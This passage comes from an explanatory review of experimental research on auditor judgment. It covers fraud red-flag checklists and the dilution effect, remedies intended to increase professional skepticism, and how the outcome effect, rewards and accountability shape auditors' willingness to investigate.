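One explanation for the poor results with red-flag checklists is dilution, the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken the effect of relevant information. Suppose a client has cut its staff's paid holiday by one day. If honest and fraudulent companies are equally likely to do that, then under Bayes' rule the fact shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the probability of fraud.

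People often judge likelihood by resemblance. Suppose an auditor knows five relevant facts about a client, and four of them match a typical fraudulent company. If the auditor then learns five irrelevant facts about holidays and property taxes, only four facts in ten match, and the client looks more ordinary even though the evidence of fraud hasn't changed.

Wood suspected that a red-flag checklist makes this worse by giving auditors a ready-made picture of a fraudulent company to compare the client with. To test this, she gave 140 senior auditors from the four largest firms a case about a college textbook publisher. In the high-risk version, much of management's pay depended on aggressive sales goals, and the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats. In the low-risk version, managers earned fixed salaries and outsiders held all but one seat. Some auditors completed a checklist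 of 19 warning signs, and others had no checklist. For some auditors, the case also included six facts that partners and managers had rated as irrelevant to fraud, including the lost holiday, a cut in property taxes and last year's audit finishing slightly under budget.

The auditors rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 9, where higher numbers meant more risk than at a normal client of that size:

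| Case and method | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, checklist | 7.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| High risk, no checklist | 6.07 | 6.60 | −0.53 |
| Low risk, checklist | 5.58 | 4.82 | 0.76 |
| Low risk, no checklist | 5.61 | 5.37 | 0.24 |

Across both versions, irrelevant facts lowered checklist users' ratings by an average of 0.63 points, while other auditors' ratings rose by 0.15. When Wood asked the auditors directly, they rated nearly all six facts as having no bearing on fraud, so telling auditors to ignore irrelevant facts may not be enough.

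The result is weaker than those averages suggest. It was statistically significant on a one-sided test, which considers only differences in the predicted direction, but would have narrowly missed significance on the usual two-sided test. Checklist users differed significantly from the others only in the high-risk case. Much of that difference came from the auditors without a checklist, whose ratings went up when they read about holidays and property taxes. There is no obvious reason for that, and each of those two groups had only 15 people.

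In the high-risk case, auditors who used a checklist and saw only relevant facts gave a higher rating (7.00) than auditors without a checklist (6.07), so the checklist seems to have made them more alert. When irrelevant facts were mixed in, the two groups gave almost the same rating. Auditors rarely get a file that contains only relevant facts, so they might lose most of the checklist's benefit.

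*Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) reviews earlier experiments that did find dilution in auditors working without a list. Holding auditors accountable didn't remove the effect in two of the studies, though time pressure reduced it in one. Managers and partners were less susceptible than senior auditors, perhaps because they had learned from experience which facts to ignore.

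Eilifsen and his co-authors also describe a rival explanation. In ordinary conversation, people assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason, so participants in an experiment may use an irrelevant fact because they think the researcher wanted them to. The authors doubt that this explains what happens in audits, where people sort through mixed evidence every day. It could still apply to checklists, since an auditor may reasonably assume that an item is on the firm's official form because it matters.

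Their remedy was to present the information as counts, such as 10 clients in 1,000, and to have auditors answer in the same form instead of giving a probability. This reduced dilution but did not remove it. It helped most when the irrelevant facts were favorable to the client, which is useful because a dishonest manager has reason to supply such facts.

### The case for checklists

Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, argue that critics have drawn too broad a conclusion from the fraud experiments. Some of the criticism concerns generic checklists that auditors completed alone, using their own judgment to combine the warning signs. Boritz and Timoshenko argue that fraud checklists could be more effective than the research implies if firms made changes such as tailoring them to the client, having a team discuss them, or using a formal rule to combine the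 answers.

The objection is fair, and there is some evidence for each change. The experiment by Eining and colleagues supports formal rules, since auditors with the logistic model did better than those with a plain list. On teamwork, *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment* (Alon and Dwyer, 2010) found that groups using a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions than individuals, even though they relied on the list less. A group can argue about whether a tick matters, while an auditor working alone may move on to the next item. But the objection doesn't apply to the disclosure checklist in the Dutch experiment, because that list didn't address whether the accounting was acceptable.

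Some checklists help because they match the way auditors remember things. In *Knowledge Structure and the Estimation of Conditional Probabilities in Audit Planning*, Nelson, Libby and Bonner (1995) found that experienced auditors tend to organize their knowledge of errors by audit objective, such as whether recorded sales really happened or whether the amounts are right. Many audit tasks are instead organized by type of transaction, such as sales or payroll. The experiment indicated that this mismatch may make it harder for auditors to use their experience when estimating how likely an error is. In 1996, the same researchers found that a checklist designed to help auditors retrieve what they knew improved their probability estimates.

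Checklists also help auditors find weaknesses in a company's internal controls. In *The effect of format and experience on internal control evaluation* (Bierstaker and Thibodeau, 2006), 73 auditors evaluated a company's controls. Those who completed a questionnaire correctly identified more weaknesses than those who wrote a narrative. Many control weaknesses are easy to list in advance. For example, an employee who both receives cash and checks the bank statement could steal money and hide the theft. An auditor writing a narrative may describe both duties without noticing that one person does them. Fraud is harder to list in advance because the people committing it adapt to what auditors look for.

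A checklist can also save time without changing the auditor's judgment. In *Auditors' memory for documented evidence*, auditors who prepared checklists finished faster and spent less time reviewing the evidence than those who wrote their own notes, but both groups assessed the risk similarly. The notes contained a higher proportion of positive indicators of fraud, while checklist users were better at recognizing what they had documented. Both groups recognized documented items more often than undocumented ones, so an auditor may later struggle to remember a warning that the checklist didn't cover.

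Auditors may ignore a checklist that their firm makes optional. In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding asked 20 auditors in Sydney to think aloud while they looked for the main risks at a wine producer. The file contained 89 working papers, and some of the auditors also had an optional 20-item checklist that pointed to the key papers. Most of those who had the checklist ignored it, though a few used it to review their work at the end. On average, the 20 auditors found fewer than half of the seven significant risks.

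The recordings also suggested how the auditors decided when to stop looking. Sometimes they followed a mental list of things to find, and auditors who did this more read fewer papers. More often, they built a picture of how the client worked and looked for things that didn't fit. Auditors who did more of this tended to find more risks, with a correlation of 0.45. But when White and Harding split the auditors into halves by how much they did it, the half that did more found slightly fewer risks on average, 2.8 against 3.4. With only 20 people, the study is better evidence about how auditors search than about which method works best.

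### Lists that help and lists that lull

The wording of a checklist item determines what an auditor has to do before ticking it. An auditor can answer "Do the accounts state the discount rate?" with a quick search. To answer "What evidence from outside the company supports a discount rate of 10 percent, and what is the patent worth at 12 percent?", the auditor has to check market data and redo the calculation. Questions like the second take more time and knowledge, so a firm would have to save them for the figures that matter most. It would still need the disclosure checklist to confirm that the accounts are complete.

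A good red-flag checklist should also connect the warning signs to one another. Fraud-related tasks can be difficult because they require auditors to think strategically, as Simon notes in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification*. For the textbook publisher, that would mean asking what managers with aggressive sales goals might do to reach them and whether a board full of relatives would stop them. (Prompts that make auditors argue against their own conclusion are a separate remedy.)

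Tailoring a checklist to the client removes irrelevant items, which should help against dilution. But management may have already reassured the auditor who decides what is irrelevant, and that auditor could delete the one question that would have exposed the problem. A firm could reduce this risk by having someone outside the audit team approve the deletions.

Formal rules for combining the answers work only if auditors trust them. Hayes describes an experiment by Davis in which auditors ignored a statistical model but partly relied on a checklist with a simple scoring rule, which they could easily verify. Forcing people to use a rule can also backfire. In another experiment that Hayes reviews, auditors required to use a formula to set a sample size first chose the size they wanted, then worked backwards to inputs that would produce it. The file would then contain a properly completed formula,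 with no sign that the auditor had chosen the size without it.

Wood suggests having a senior auditor complete the checklist and a more experienced manager assess the risk, because the manager is more resistant to dilution. But a manager who sees only the completed list can't know what the senior failed to notice.

Timing may matter too. In the Dutch experiment, the auditors completed the disclosure checklist and then judged the accounting. A firm could easily reverse the order by having auditors record their view of the accounting before they open the checklist. An auditor who had already written that the €100 million cost estimate looked too low would be less easily swayed by eleven ticks. None of these experiments tested that order, and it wouldn't help an auditor who started out too trusting.

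## Which ways of structuring a judgment make auditors more skeptical?

Auditors tend to become more skeptical of an explanation when they have to write down why it might be wrong or record the evidence against it. More than one research team has found this with practicing auditors. There is less evidence that it helps to put auditors in a particular frame of mind, tell them to presume doubt, or teach them a warning sign of deception. A method that makes auditors doubt a wrong judgment can also make them doubt a right one.

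### What counts as holding up

An experiment can make a remedy look better than it is. Auditors might rate the risk of fraud higher after a prompt because the prompt hinted at the expected answer, or they might become just as suspicious of honest companies. Six questions help in judging whether a remedy has held up:

- Has anyone repeated the experiment using the same method?
- Has more than one research team found the effect?
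- Were the participants practicing auditors?
- Did the case have a known right answer?
- Did auditors catch more errors without raising more false alarms?
- Did the effect last beyond the experiment?

If a prompt leads auditors to value the battery patent at $38 million instead of $42 million, it has made them more skeptical. It has improved their judgment only if the patent is worth less than management said. To count false alarms, researchers also need a case in which management is right.

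None of the experiments below would pass all six tests, so the grades at the end of this section are looser. "Repeated" means at least two teams found a similar benefit among auditors, even if they used different cases. "Single studies" means the support comes from one team or from tests of related methods. "Doubtful" means the results conflict, or a remedy has made auditors more suspicious without evidence that it improves their accuracy.

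### Skeptical mindsets and skeptical attitudes

In *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory*, Nolder and Kadous distinguish between how auditors handle evidence and what they believe and feel about it. An auditor with a skeptical mindset searches widely, notices contradictions and weighs both sides. An auditor with a skeptical attitude believes that a particular claim is risky, or feels uneasy about it. Researchers can measure the mindset by planting contradictions in a case and counting how many the auditors find, and the attitude by asking for a risk rating.

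Two auditors might both rate the patent's value as highly risky, one because the budget shows half the production line closing and the other because the finance director was rude. Only the auditor who read the budget knows what to test. Nolder and Kadous warn that researchers who collect only risk ratings can mistake a vague bad feeling for useful skepticism.

Their distinction suggests that changing how auditors process evidence should help them find specific problems, while only making them suspicious may lead to more testing in the wrong places. Attitudes still matter because they drive action. When beliefs and feelings conflict, people tend to follow their feelings, so an auditor who has worked out that eight years is too long may still do nothing if they feel the client is safe. Nolder and Kadous expect an appeal to emotion, such as a reminder of penalties, to change behavior more than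 training does in such cases.

They also argue that both mindsets and attitudes depend heavily on the situation, so firms can change them more easily than their staff's personalities. These predictions come from psychological theory, and the experiments on remedies have tested only some of them.

### Writing a counterexplanation

People who explain an event come to think it more likely. A counterexplanation, which is a set of reasons why a judgment might be wrong, is meant to offset this effect. *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment* (Chung, 1997) describes an experiment in which students read a patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have given money to the Peace Corps. The researchers then told them that nobody knew what the patient had done. The students still thought the donation more likely because they had explained it. Auditing standards require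 auditors to document the reasons for their conclusions, so writing the documentation could make them more confident in a wrong one.

In *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review*, Koonce (1990) tested this on auditors examining an unusual change in a company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the goods it sold. Such a change can have an innocent cause. Suppose a company has a 20 percent margin on basic products and a 50 percent margin on premium ones. If premium products grow from half of sales to 60 percent, the overall margin rises from 35 to 38 percent without any error in the accounts. But invented sales could produce the same rise.

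Auditors who explained in writing how an innocent cause could account for the change became more confident in that cause, while those who wrote a counterexplanation became less confident.

The order in which auditors wrote the explanation and counterexplanation also seemed to matter. Chung reports that in the version Koonce published in 1992, counterexplaining reduced auditors' belief in the innocent cause only if they had explained that cause first. Koonce had predicted the opposite and noted that the finding needed replication. Auditors also found it harder to start with the counterexplanation, which may account for the result. In one of Chung's experiments, on a company's internal controls, the arguments participants wrote first had more influence. The evidence is therefore too mixed for a firm to prescribe an order.

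Other researchers have found that counterexplanations change auditors' minds, though not always for good reasons. Chung describes a 1990 study by Heiman in which auditors judged how likely it was that a particular error had caused some unusual financial ratios. Considering five alternative causes made them think the error less likely. In a second experiment, auditors' judgments were affected by the number of alternatives but not by their strength. This is a weakness because one strong reason to doubt the patent's value, such as the closure of the production line, should outweigh several weak ones.

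Chung went further and tested whether counterexplaining improves accuracy. The participants were 64 teams of three and 75 individuals, with about a year of audit experience on average. They judged a company's inventory balance, which management had misstated, on a scale from 1 ("fairly stated") to 9 ("not fairly stated"). They then considered and wrote down why their judgment might be right or why it might be wrong, and judged the balance again. The table shows their final ratings, with higher numbers closer to the truth:

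| Initial judgment | Wrote reasons it might be right | Wrote reasons it might be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2.97 | 3.84 |
| Right | 7.21 | 6.41 |

Counterexplaining seemed to improve wrong judgments, but the effect fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The gap in the table also overstates the effect, because participants who counterexplained a wrong judgment had started slightly closer to the truth. The harm to right judgments was statistically significant.

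The harm was fairly mild, however. Counterexplaining made participants with a sound judgment less sure of it, but none of them switched to the wrong answer when they had to give a yes-or-no verdict. Four teams and one individual switched from the wrong answer to the right one.

In this case, something was wrong with the inventory, and counterexplaining made the auditors who suspected this less suspicious. The method weakens whatever view the auditor already holds. A firm that wants more skepticism could require a counterexplanation only when an auditor is about to accept management's figure, but auditors would then probably question more correct figures.

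Working in teams made a bigger difference than counterexplaining. Before anyone wrote reasons, 57 percent of the teams gave the right verdict, compared with 25 percent of the individuals. If each auditor has a 25 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of three is right is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 percent. The teams therefore did about as well as if they had adopted the right answer whenever one member had it. The team members were slightly more experienced, but Chung found that teams still did better after adjusting for this.

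### Estimating before seeing management's figure

Another remedy is for auditors to form their own expectation before they see management's number. For the patent, an auditor might conclude from market data that the coating will sell for six years, which gives a value of about $34.8 million. The auditor would also decide in advance how large a difference to tolerate, say $3 million. Management's $42.7 million is almost $8 million higher, so it would need an explanation.

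The aim is to keep someone else's answer from influencing auditors who are supposed to reach their own. That influence is well established, and Majors replicated earlier findings of it using working papers with last year's answers filled in.

The evidence for the remedy is less direct. In the experiment by Earley and her co-authors, auditors who wrote down their own assessment of each control problem were less open to management's influence. In *The effects of counterexplanation and source of hypothesis on developing audit judgment*, Chung and Monroe (1999) studied whether auditing students would be less biased if they came up with their own hypothesis than if an instructor gave them one. Chung reports that in the pair's 1996 paper, students who were given a hypothesis favored evidence that confirmed it, while those who generated their own did not. None of these experiments had practicing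 auditors commit to a dollar figure before seeing management's.

Forming an independent expectation could also help an auditor find what management left out. Mauldin and Wolfe explain that when a weakness in a company's controls causes its estimates to omit important inputs, auditing standards require auditors to use tests that can find the omissions. In the earlier contract example, an auditor who based an expectation on the engineers' reports would also miss the forgotten $2 million of costs. But if similar contracts had each cost $10 million, an auditor who used that figure would expect revenue of $4 million instead of $5 million and ask about the difference.

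The auditor's expectation also has to be precise enough that management's figure could fall outside it. If the auditor treats any life between five and nine years as reasonable, the patent could be worth anything from about $30 million to $46 million. Management's $42.7 million falls within that range, so the comparison gives little evidence that the figure is right.

### Recording the evidence against management

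Auditors sometimes find evidence against an estimate and then explain it away. *Improving Auditors' Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management's Estimate Assumptions* (Austin, Hammersley and Ricci, 2019) attributes this to an initial preference for supporting management's accounting, which affects how auditors interpret everything they read afterwards. An auditor who wants to accept the patent's value might note that the production line is closing but add that the company can probably outsource the work.

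In an experiment by Austin and colleagues, some auditors focused on documenting evidence that supported their preliminary conclusion, while others focused on documenting evidence both for and against it. The auditors with the balanced focus wrote less dismissively about evidence that contradicted management, evaluated a biased estimate better, and took better follow-up action. The researchers found that the balanced focus changed both how auditors interpreted the contradicting evidence and how much of it they wrote down.

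A 2015 study by Cohen and colleagues, summarized by IFAC, found a similar effect from changing the wording of audit guidance. Different versions required auditors to obtain evidence to "support," "oppose," or "support and oppose" management's claims about an asset's fair value. Auditors who had to do both were more skeptical and gave lower estimates. A lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, so the experiment by Austin and colleagues, in which management's estimate was known to be biased, is stronger evidence of an improvement.

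These results seem to conflict with Agoglia's experiment, in which component memos made auditors more optimistic even though the memos covered both sides. The results may differ because a component memo includes a company's many ordinary strengths, whereas an auditor who asks what contradicts an eight-year life for the coating searches more narrowly. None of these experiments compared the two approaches directly, but the narrower question seems safer.

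Neither Austin's result nor Cohen's shows what happens when management's estimate is sound. A determined auditor can find an objection to almost any forecast, so some of the extra skepticism would probably be directed at sound estimates.

### Deliberative mindsets

Psychologists distinguish between a deliberative mindset, in which people are still weighing what to do, and an implemental one, in which they have decided and want to carry out their plan. People in an implemental mindset tend to focus on obviously relevant information and interpret it in favor of that plan. Nolder and Kadous argue that auditing standards describe something close to a deliberative mindset, while routinely checking off tasks encourages an implemental one.

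They cite an experiment by Griffith, Hammersley, Kadous and Young (2015) as evidence that deliberation helps with complex estimates. Auditors who noticed problems in incidental information and weighed the evidence more evenly made more appropriately skeptical judgments about a biased estimate. In the patent case, the closure of the production line is incidental information, because it appears in a budget that the auditor may be reading for another purpose. Auditors described missing this sort of link when they checked estimates piece by piece.

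Auditors may also search more widely when they think about what interests them in their work. IFAC summarizes an experiment by Kadous and Zhou in which prompting auditors to think about this intrinsic motivation made them more skeptical and less reliant on specialists. *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment* (Zhou, 2018) found that emphasizing intrinsic motivation led auditors to consider more evidence against the conclusion their incentives favored, and those incentives then had less influence on their judgments.

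These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group of researchers. Kadous co-wrote the mindset theory, the experiment on deliberation and one of the two studies of intrinsic motivation, and Zhou worked on both motivation studies. A replication by an unconnected team would add more than another variation by the same people.

However, according to IFAC, a 2015 study by Wolfe and colleagues found that auditors who thought intuitively were more skeptical than those who thought analytically. Nolder and Kadous's distinction may explain this, since intuition might make auditors more uneasy about a claim without helping them find what is wrong with it. But if intuition also makes auditors more accurate, a prompt that encourages slow deliberation could do harm.

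### Thinking about how or why

Researchers have also tried to make auditors more skeptical by having them think more abstractly or concretely. According to construal level theory, which inspired this approach, thinking about why something happens directs attention to the big picture, while thinking about how it happens directs attention to detail. An auditor thinking abstractly could ask why the patent's value might be wrong, and one thinking concretely could ask how management arrived at eight years.

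Experiments have found that both abstract and concrete thinking can make auditors more skeptical. *Can Multitasking Influence Professional Skepticism?* (Fehrenbacher, Triki and Weisner) describes work by Rasso (2015), who found that documentation instructions that promoted abstract thinking made auditors more skeptical of complex estimates. Backof, Carpenter and Thayer (2018) found that auditors were more skeptical when they thought concretely about how management had reached an assumption.

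Fehrenbacher and colleagues argue that abstract thinking should help auditors make sense of broad, incomplete evidence, while concrete thinking should help with a narrow, complete set. They tested this in two experiments with experienced auditors, who first completed an abstract or concrete task for one client and then judged an unrelated matter for another.

In one experiment, the auditors had a narrow set of evidence about whether a client could collect a customer's debt, and those who had started with the concrete task were more skeptical. In the other, they had an analysis of the digits in the client's inventory figures, based on Benford's law. In many large sets of genuine numbers, the share that begins with the digit d is about log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30 percent start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent start with 9. The client's data didn't fit this pattern, which suggested a problem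 but didn't prove one. This time, the auditors who had started with the abstract task were more skeptical.

The researchers predicted both results, which makes their explanation more credible. But the experiments also differed in the accounts and kinds of analysis they involved, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of complete evidence. The advice would also be hard to follow, because an auditor would need to know whether the evidence was complete to choose the right way of thinking, and that is often what the auditor is trying to find out.

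Some prompts may also have made auditors more skeptical simply by having them argue against the client. In a 2016 study that Fehrenbacher and colleagues describe, Backof and her co-authors encouraged abstract thinking by asking auditors to consider why a transaction should follow the accounting method that the client did *not* prefer. That is very close to asking for a counterexplanation.

The effect of these prompts can also depend on what else auditors have in mind. In *How Does "Fit" Versus "Non-fit" Affect Audits of Estimates?*, Hong (2019) had 216 senior auditors assess the discount rate for an asset. The client wanted a low rate, which made the asset look more valuable, but the case contained several facts that undermined the client's reasons. Hong prompted the auditors to think either concretely or abstractly, and to focus either on their duties or on their hopes.

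Earlier psychology suggested that concrete thinking works well with a focus on duties and abstract thinking with a focus on hopes. Hong therefore expected auditors given a matching pair of prompts to do better, but they did worse. Hong then compared auditors by how engaged they had been before the prompts, measured by whether they had passed some initial checks. Mismatched prompts worked better for the 82 percent who had passed, while matching prompts seemed to help the others. Hong proposed this explanation after seeing the unexpected result, so it needs to be tested separately.

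All of these studies rely on psychological theories developed outside auditing. The audit experiments can't show whether those theories would hold up in large replications, where many laboratories run the same procedure. Even a successful replication wouldn't show that the theories apply to auditors, because psychologists often used simple tasks such as solving anagrams or squeezing a handgrip, and Hong found the reverse of the usual pattern in a realistic audit case. The grades below for the mindset and framing remedies are therefore based only on their results with auditors.

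### Presuming doubt

Quadackers found a link between presumptive doubt as a trait and skeptical judgments. This gives only limited support for firms telling auditors to suspect an error until the evidence shows otherwise, because it doesn't show how that instruction would affect a neutral auditor.

In the experiment closest to such an instruction, reported by IFAC, Parlee and colleagues had auditors read a story with a metaphor about how people who provide information might deceive. The auditors were more skeptical in a later audit task. Nolder and Kadous's theory would explain this mainly as a change in attitude, which might lead auditors to do more work without showing them where to look.

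Lowering the threshold for suspicion catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. In a hypothetical audit, 10 of 100 estimates are inflated, and the auditor normally questions five of them, along with nine sound ones. If told to presume doubt, the auditor might question eight inflated estimates and 27 sound ones, leaving 35 to investigate instead of 14. If the budget stayed the same, each would get less than half as much attention, and the auditor might investigate the three extra inflated estimates but still miss the errors in some of them.

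### Training auditors to notice a warning sign

Auditors can detect deception better if they learn what to look for. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) tested 31 current and retired audit professionals, most of them partners or directors, with an average of 24 years' experience. Each auditor examined excerpts from four conference calls in which chief executives answered analysts' questions about their companies' results. The auditors then decided whether each company was probably committing fraud.

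About half of the auditors also read that people often feel uncomfortable when they say something they know is untrue, and that signs of this discomfort can help detect deception. The instruction didn't list which words or sounds to look for.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified fraud companies | 43% | 70% |
| Correctly cleared other companies | 83% | 72% |

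The improvement on fraud companies was statistically significant, while the drop in accuracy on the other companies was not. But with so few auditors, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase in false alarms.

Signal detection theory measures auditors' ability to detect fraud separately from their willingness to suspect it. If H is the share of frauds that auditors catch and F is the share of honest companies they wrongly suspect, their ability to tell the two apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. On the figures above, d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.1, while their bias towards clearing a company, −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2, fell from about 0.6 to almost zero. So the auditors seem to have become somewhat better at spotting fraud, but much of the increase in frauds caught came from a greater willingness to suspect fraud.

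That willingness was appropriate in the experiment, because the researchers had told the auditors that half the companies in the pool were fraudulent. Fraud is much rarer in ordinary audits. If 20 out of 1,000 companies were fraudulent, then at the rates in the table, the instruction would help auditors catch about five more frauds, but they would also wrongly suspect about 108 more honest companies.

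There is some evidence that the instruction improved how auditors handled the material. They wrote more about warning signs when the company was fraudulent, and they were better at picking out the sentences related to the fraud. Finding those sentences helps an auditor know which account to test.

The researchers' choice of excerpts probably made the instruction look more effective than it would be in practice. They selected most of the companies so that the chief executives of the fraudulent ones showed more vocal signs of discomfort. They included two companies that went against this pattern, but the cue was still more reliable than it would be in a random sample. The researchers may also have misclassified some companies, because they counted a company as fraudulent if it had restated its results and then faced a class action, which doesn't prove that anyone lied.

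Hobson and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Lee and Welker in which training didn't help accountants detect deception in simulated interviews. One specific cue may be easier to use than general training, but the studies used different materials and participants, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The auditors in the conference-call experiment also saw the instruction before each company. They might not remember to look for discomfort months later without a reminder.

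### How the remedies compare

None of these studies exactly repeated an earlier experiment or retested the same auditors weeks later, so the table compares the remedies on the other four questions. The grade for counterexplanation reflects how well it changes auditors' minds, because Chung's results on accuracy were mixed.

| Remedy | More than one team? | Practicing auditors? | Known right answer? | False alarms | Grade |
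|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a counterexplanation | Yes | Yes | In one experiment | Not measured, but it weakened correct judgments | Repeated |
| Record evidence for and against | Yes | Yes | Known bias in one experiment | Unknown | Repeated |
| Form an expectation before seeing management's figure | Only for related methods | In one of two related studies | No | Unknown | Single studies |
| Adopt a deliberative mindset | No | Yes | Known bias | Unknown | Single studies |
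| Think about intrinsic motivation | Overlapping teams | Yes | Known bias in one experiment | Unknown | Single studies |
| Learn a specific warning sign | No | Yes, some retired | Mostly | Rose from 17% to 28%, not statistically significant | Single studies |
| Think abstractly or concretely | Yes, with conflicting results | Yes | In some experiments | Unknown | Doubtful |
| Presume doubt | No, only a related prompt | Yes, for the related prompt | Unknown | Likely to rise | Doubtful |

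## Do incentives and accountability make auditors more skeptical?

Incentives and accountability can make auditors more skeptical, but several attempts to use them have made no difference or have backfired. Suppose an auditor doubts the forecast that the battery coating will sell for eight years. Checking will take days, push the audit over budget and annoy the finance director, and the forecast may turn out to be sound. In experiments, supervisors rated auditors lower when this kind of checking found no error than when it found one, even though the reason for checking was just as good.

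### The outcome effect

People judge an auditor's extra checking by whether it found an error, not by whether it was sensible at the time, which researchers call the outcome effect. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) tested for it in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* by asking 96 audit seniors from one international firm to evaluate a fictional staff auditor named Sam. Sam had investigated why a client's sporting goods division reported rising revenue while its workforce and production space shrank. The division had outsourced some of its work overseas. Some seniors read that this explained the mismatch and the accounts were right, while others read that the overseas operation had recorded revenue too early. Sam's reasons for investigating were the same in both versions.

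Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment, in a paper with the same main title, with 89 seniors from two large firms who had more experience of evaluating staff. They also tested a remedy. For about half of the seniors, the budget file explained what Sam had noticed, which auditing standards called for more work and what Sam had done about it. The seniors rated Sam's performance from −5 to +5, where zero meant "met expectations":

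| Experiment | Sam found no error | Sam found an error |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.69 | 3.18 |
| 2019, no explanation in the budget file | 1.63 | 3.17 |
| 2019, explanation in the budget file | 1.67 | 3.35 |

(The 2016 figures are for seniors who read that Sam had kept the supervisor informed, as Sam did throughout the replication.)

The effect was almost exactly the same size the second time, and the explanation didn't reduce it. When Sam found no error, the seniors saw less benefit in the work, so they were more likely to see the hours as "lost time" and to rate Sam lower. The explanation may have made them slightly more willing to call the hours a normal cost of an audit, but it didn't change their ratings of Sam. About a fifth of the seniors misremembered whether they had seen a detailed explanation, which could have hidden a small benefit. However, the team reports that it failed to reduce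 the effect in three separate studies.

The 2016 experiment had already tested two other remedies, closer consultation between Sam and the supervisor and stronger support from the client's audit committee, and neither removed the effect. Schaefer and Brazel report in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* that the effect persisted even when the evaluators had approved the extra work.

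This is one of the best-replicated findings in the research on skepticism, but Brazel and Schaefer worked on both papers, so a test by an unconnected team would still be useful. The researchers' word "penalize" is a little strong, because even when Sam found nothing, the average rating was well above "met expectations." The replication had no version in which Sam ignored the warning sign, so it can't show whether an auditor is better off checking it or ignoring it.

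### Why rare errors make checking unrewarding

The missing comparison matters because most warning signs turn out to have an innocent explanation. If p is the chance that a warning sign reflects a real error, the replication's averages give an auditor who investigates an expected rating of

3.26p + 1.65(1 − p).

If one warning sign in 20 is a real error, the expected rating from investigating is about 1.73. If a colleague who ignores warning signs and finishes on budget gets a rating of 2 (an invented figure), investigating gives the better expected rating only when p is above about 22 percent. If the colleague's rating were 1.5, investigating would give the better expected rating at any value of p.

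The firm's interests may differ. Suppose each investigation takes 10 hours and a missed error eventually leads to 500 hours of corrections and legal work for the firm. Investigating all 20 warning signs takes 200 hours and saves 500, so the firm should want its staff to do it. But 19 of the 20 investigations will earn the lower rating, and an auditor may conclude from experience that they were a waste of time.

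Frequent false alarms seem to make auditors less skeptical. In an experiment by Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), practicing auditors responded with less skepticism to red flags from a data analysis tool when the tool produced more false positives. Some of that is reasonable, since a flag from an unreliable tool is weaker evidence, but auditors may also discount the few flags that matter.

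When auditors are short of time, a check that earns them no reward is even less attractive. Schaefer and Brazel describe a survey by Persellin and colleagues in which auditors said they often worked past the number of hours at which they thought quality began to suffer. Forty percent said that their judgment, including their skepticism, became impaired.

One possible remedy is to have supervisors rate the decision to investigate before anyone knows the result, so they can't hold the result against Sam. The published experiments haven't tested this, and it would be awkward in practice because supervisors usually follow the work as it happens.

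### Paying for checks that find nothing

In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer ran three experiments on rewarding auditors for sensible checks that find no error, which is an obvious response to the outcome effect. They found that such a reward can make auditors less skeptical on their next task, even when that task contains red flags.

Their explanation is that an auditor who has gone over budget and found nothing expects a poor evaluation, so a reward comes as a pleasant surprise. People who feel ahead tend to protect what they have. The auditor therefore avoids another risky investigation, becomes less sensitive to red flags and is less willing to tell a manager about serious ones.

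Consistent rewards worked better. When a supervisor rewarded this kind of checking every time, auditors became less averse to risk and more skeptical. Auditors can predict from a supervisor's steady record, but not from one bonus, what will happen after their next fruitless investigation. Consistent rewards are hard to introduce because staff auditors work for several supervisors in a year, and one who rewards sensible checks may not outweigh three who don't.

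Some supervisors are more likely than others to reward good checking regardless of what it finds. NC State's *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors* (2021) reports on the reward experiments, and a separate NC State article describes the same three researchers' study of which supervisors give such rewards. Supervisors who had worked in a culture of consultation, where junior and senior staff discussed questions freely, were more likely to give them. In the 2016 experiment, consulting the supervisor made little difference to Sam's rating, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Years in an open culture may change a supervisor's attitude in a way that a few conversations about one account can't. But the people who thrive in such a culture may also have been fairer judges to begin with.

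### Accountability for the process

Firms can also hold auditors accountable by requiring them to justify their work to someone else. That reviewer can judge whether the auditor's answer was right (outcome accountability) or how the auditor reached it (process accountability). Judging the process seems better suited to skepticism, since whether a check was sensible doesn't depend on what it finds. Zhou (2018), in *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, cites a 2015 study by Kim and Trotman as finding that process accountability increased auditors' skepticism more than outcome accountability did.

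Zhou's own experiment, from a doctoral dissertation, had less encouraging results. In it, 149 auditors, nearly all experienced seniors, judged whether a client's forecast of revenue growth was reasonable. The client was using the forecast to defend the value of its goodwill, the amount it had paid for a business above the value of that business's identifiable assets. Auditors could open up to 14 pieces of evidence. Each had a title, such as "Intensified market competition," that showed whether it supported or undermined the forecast, so Zhou could see which kind of evidence auditors looked for.

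Zhou gave the auditors a reason to prefer one answer. Some read that their firm worried about staff wasting money on needless investigations, and others read that it worried about staff accepting clients' explanations uncritically. Before starting, one group learned that they would have to justify their conclusion in a memo and that someone would assess whether their process met auditing standards. Another group ranked reasons for enjoying their work, to bring their intrinsic motivation to mind. A control group ranked reasons for eating at a restaurant.

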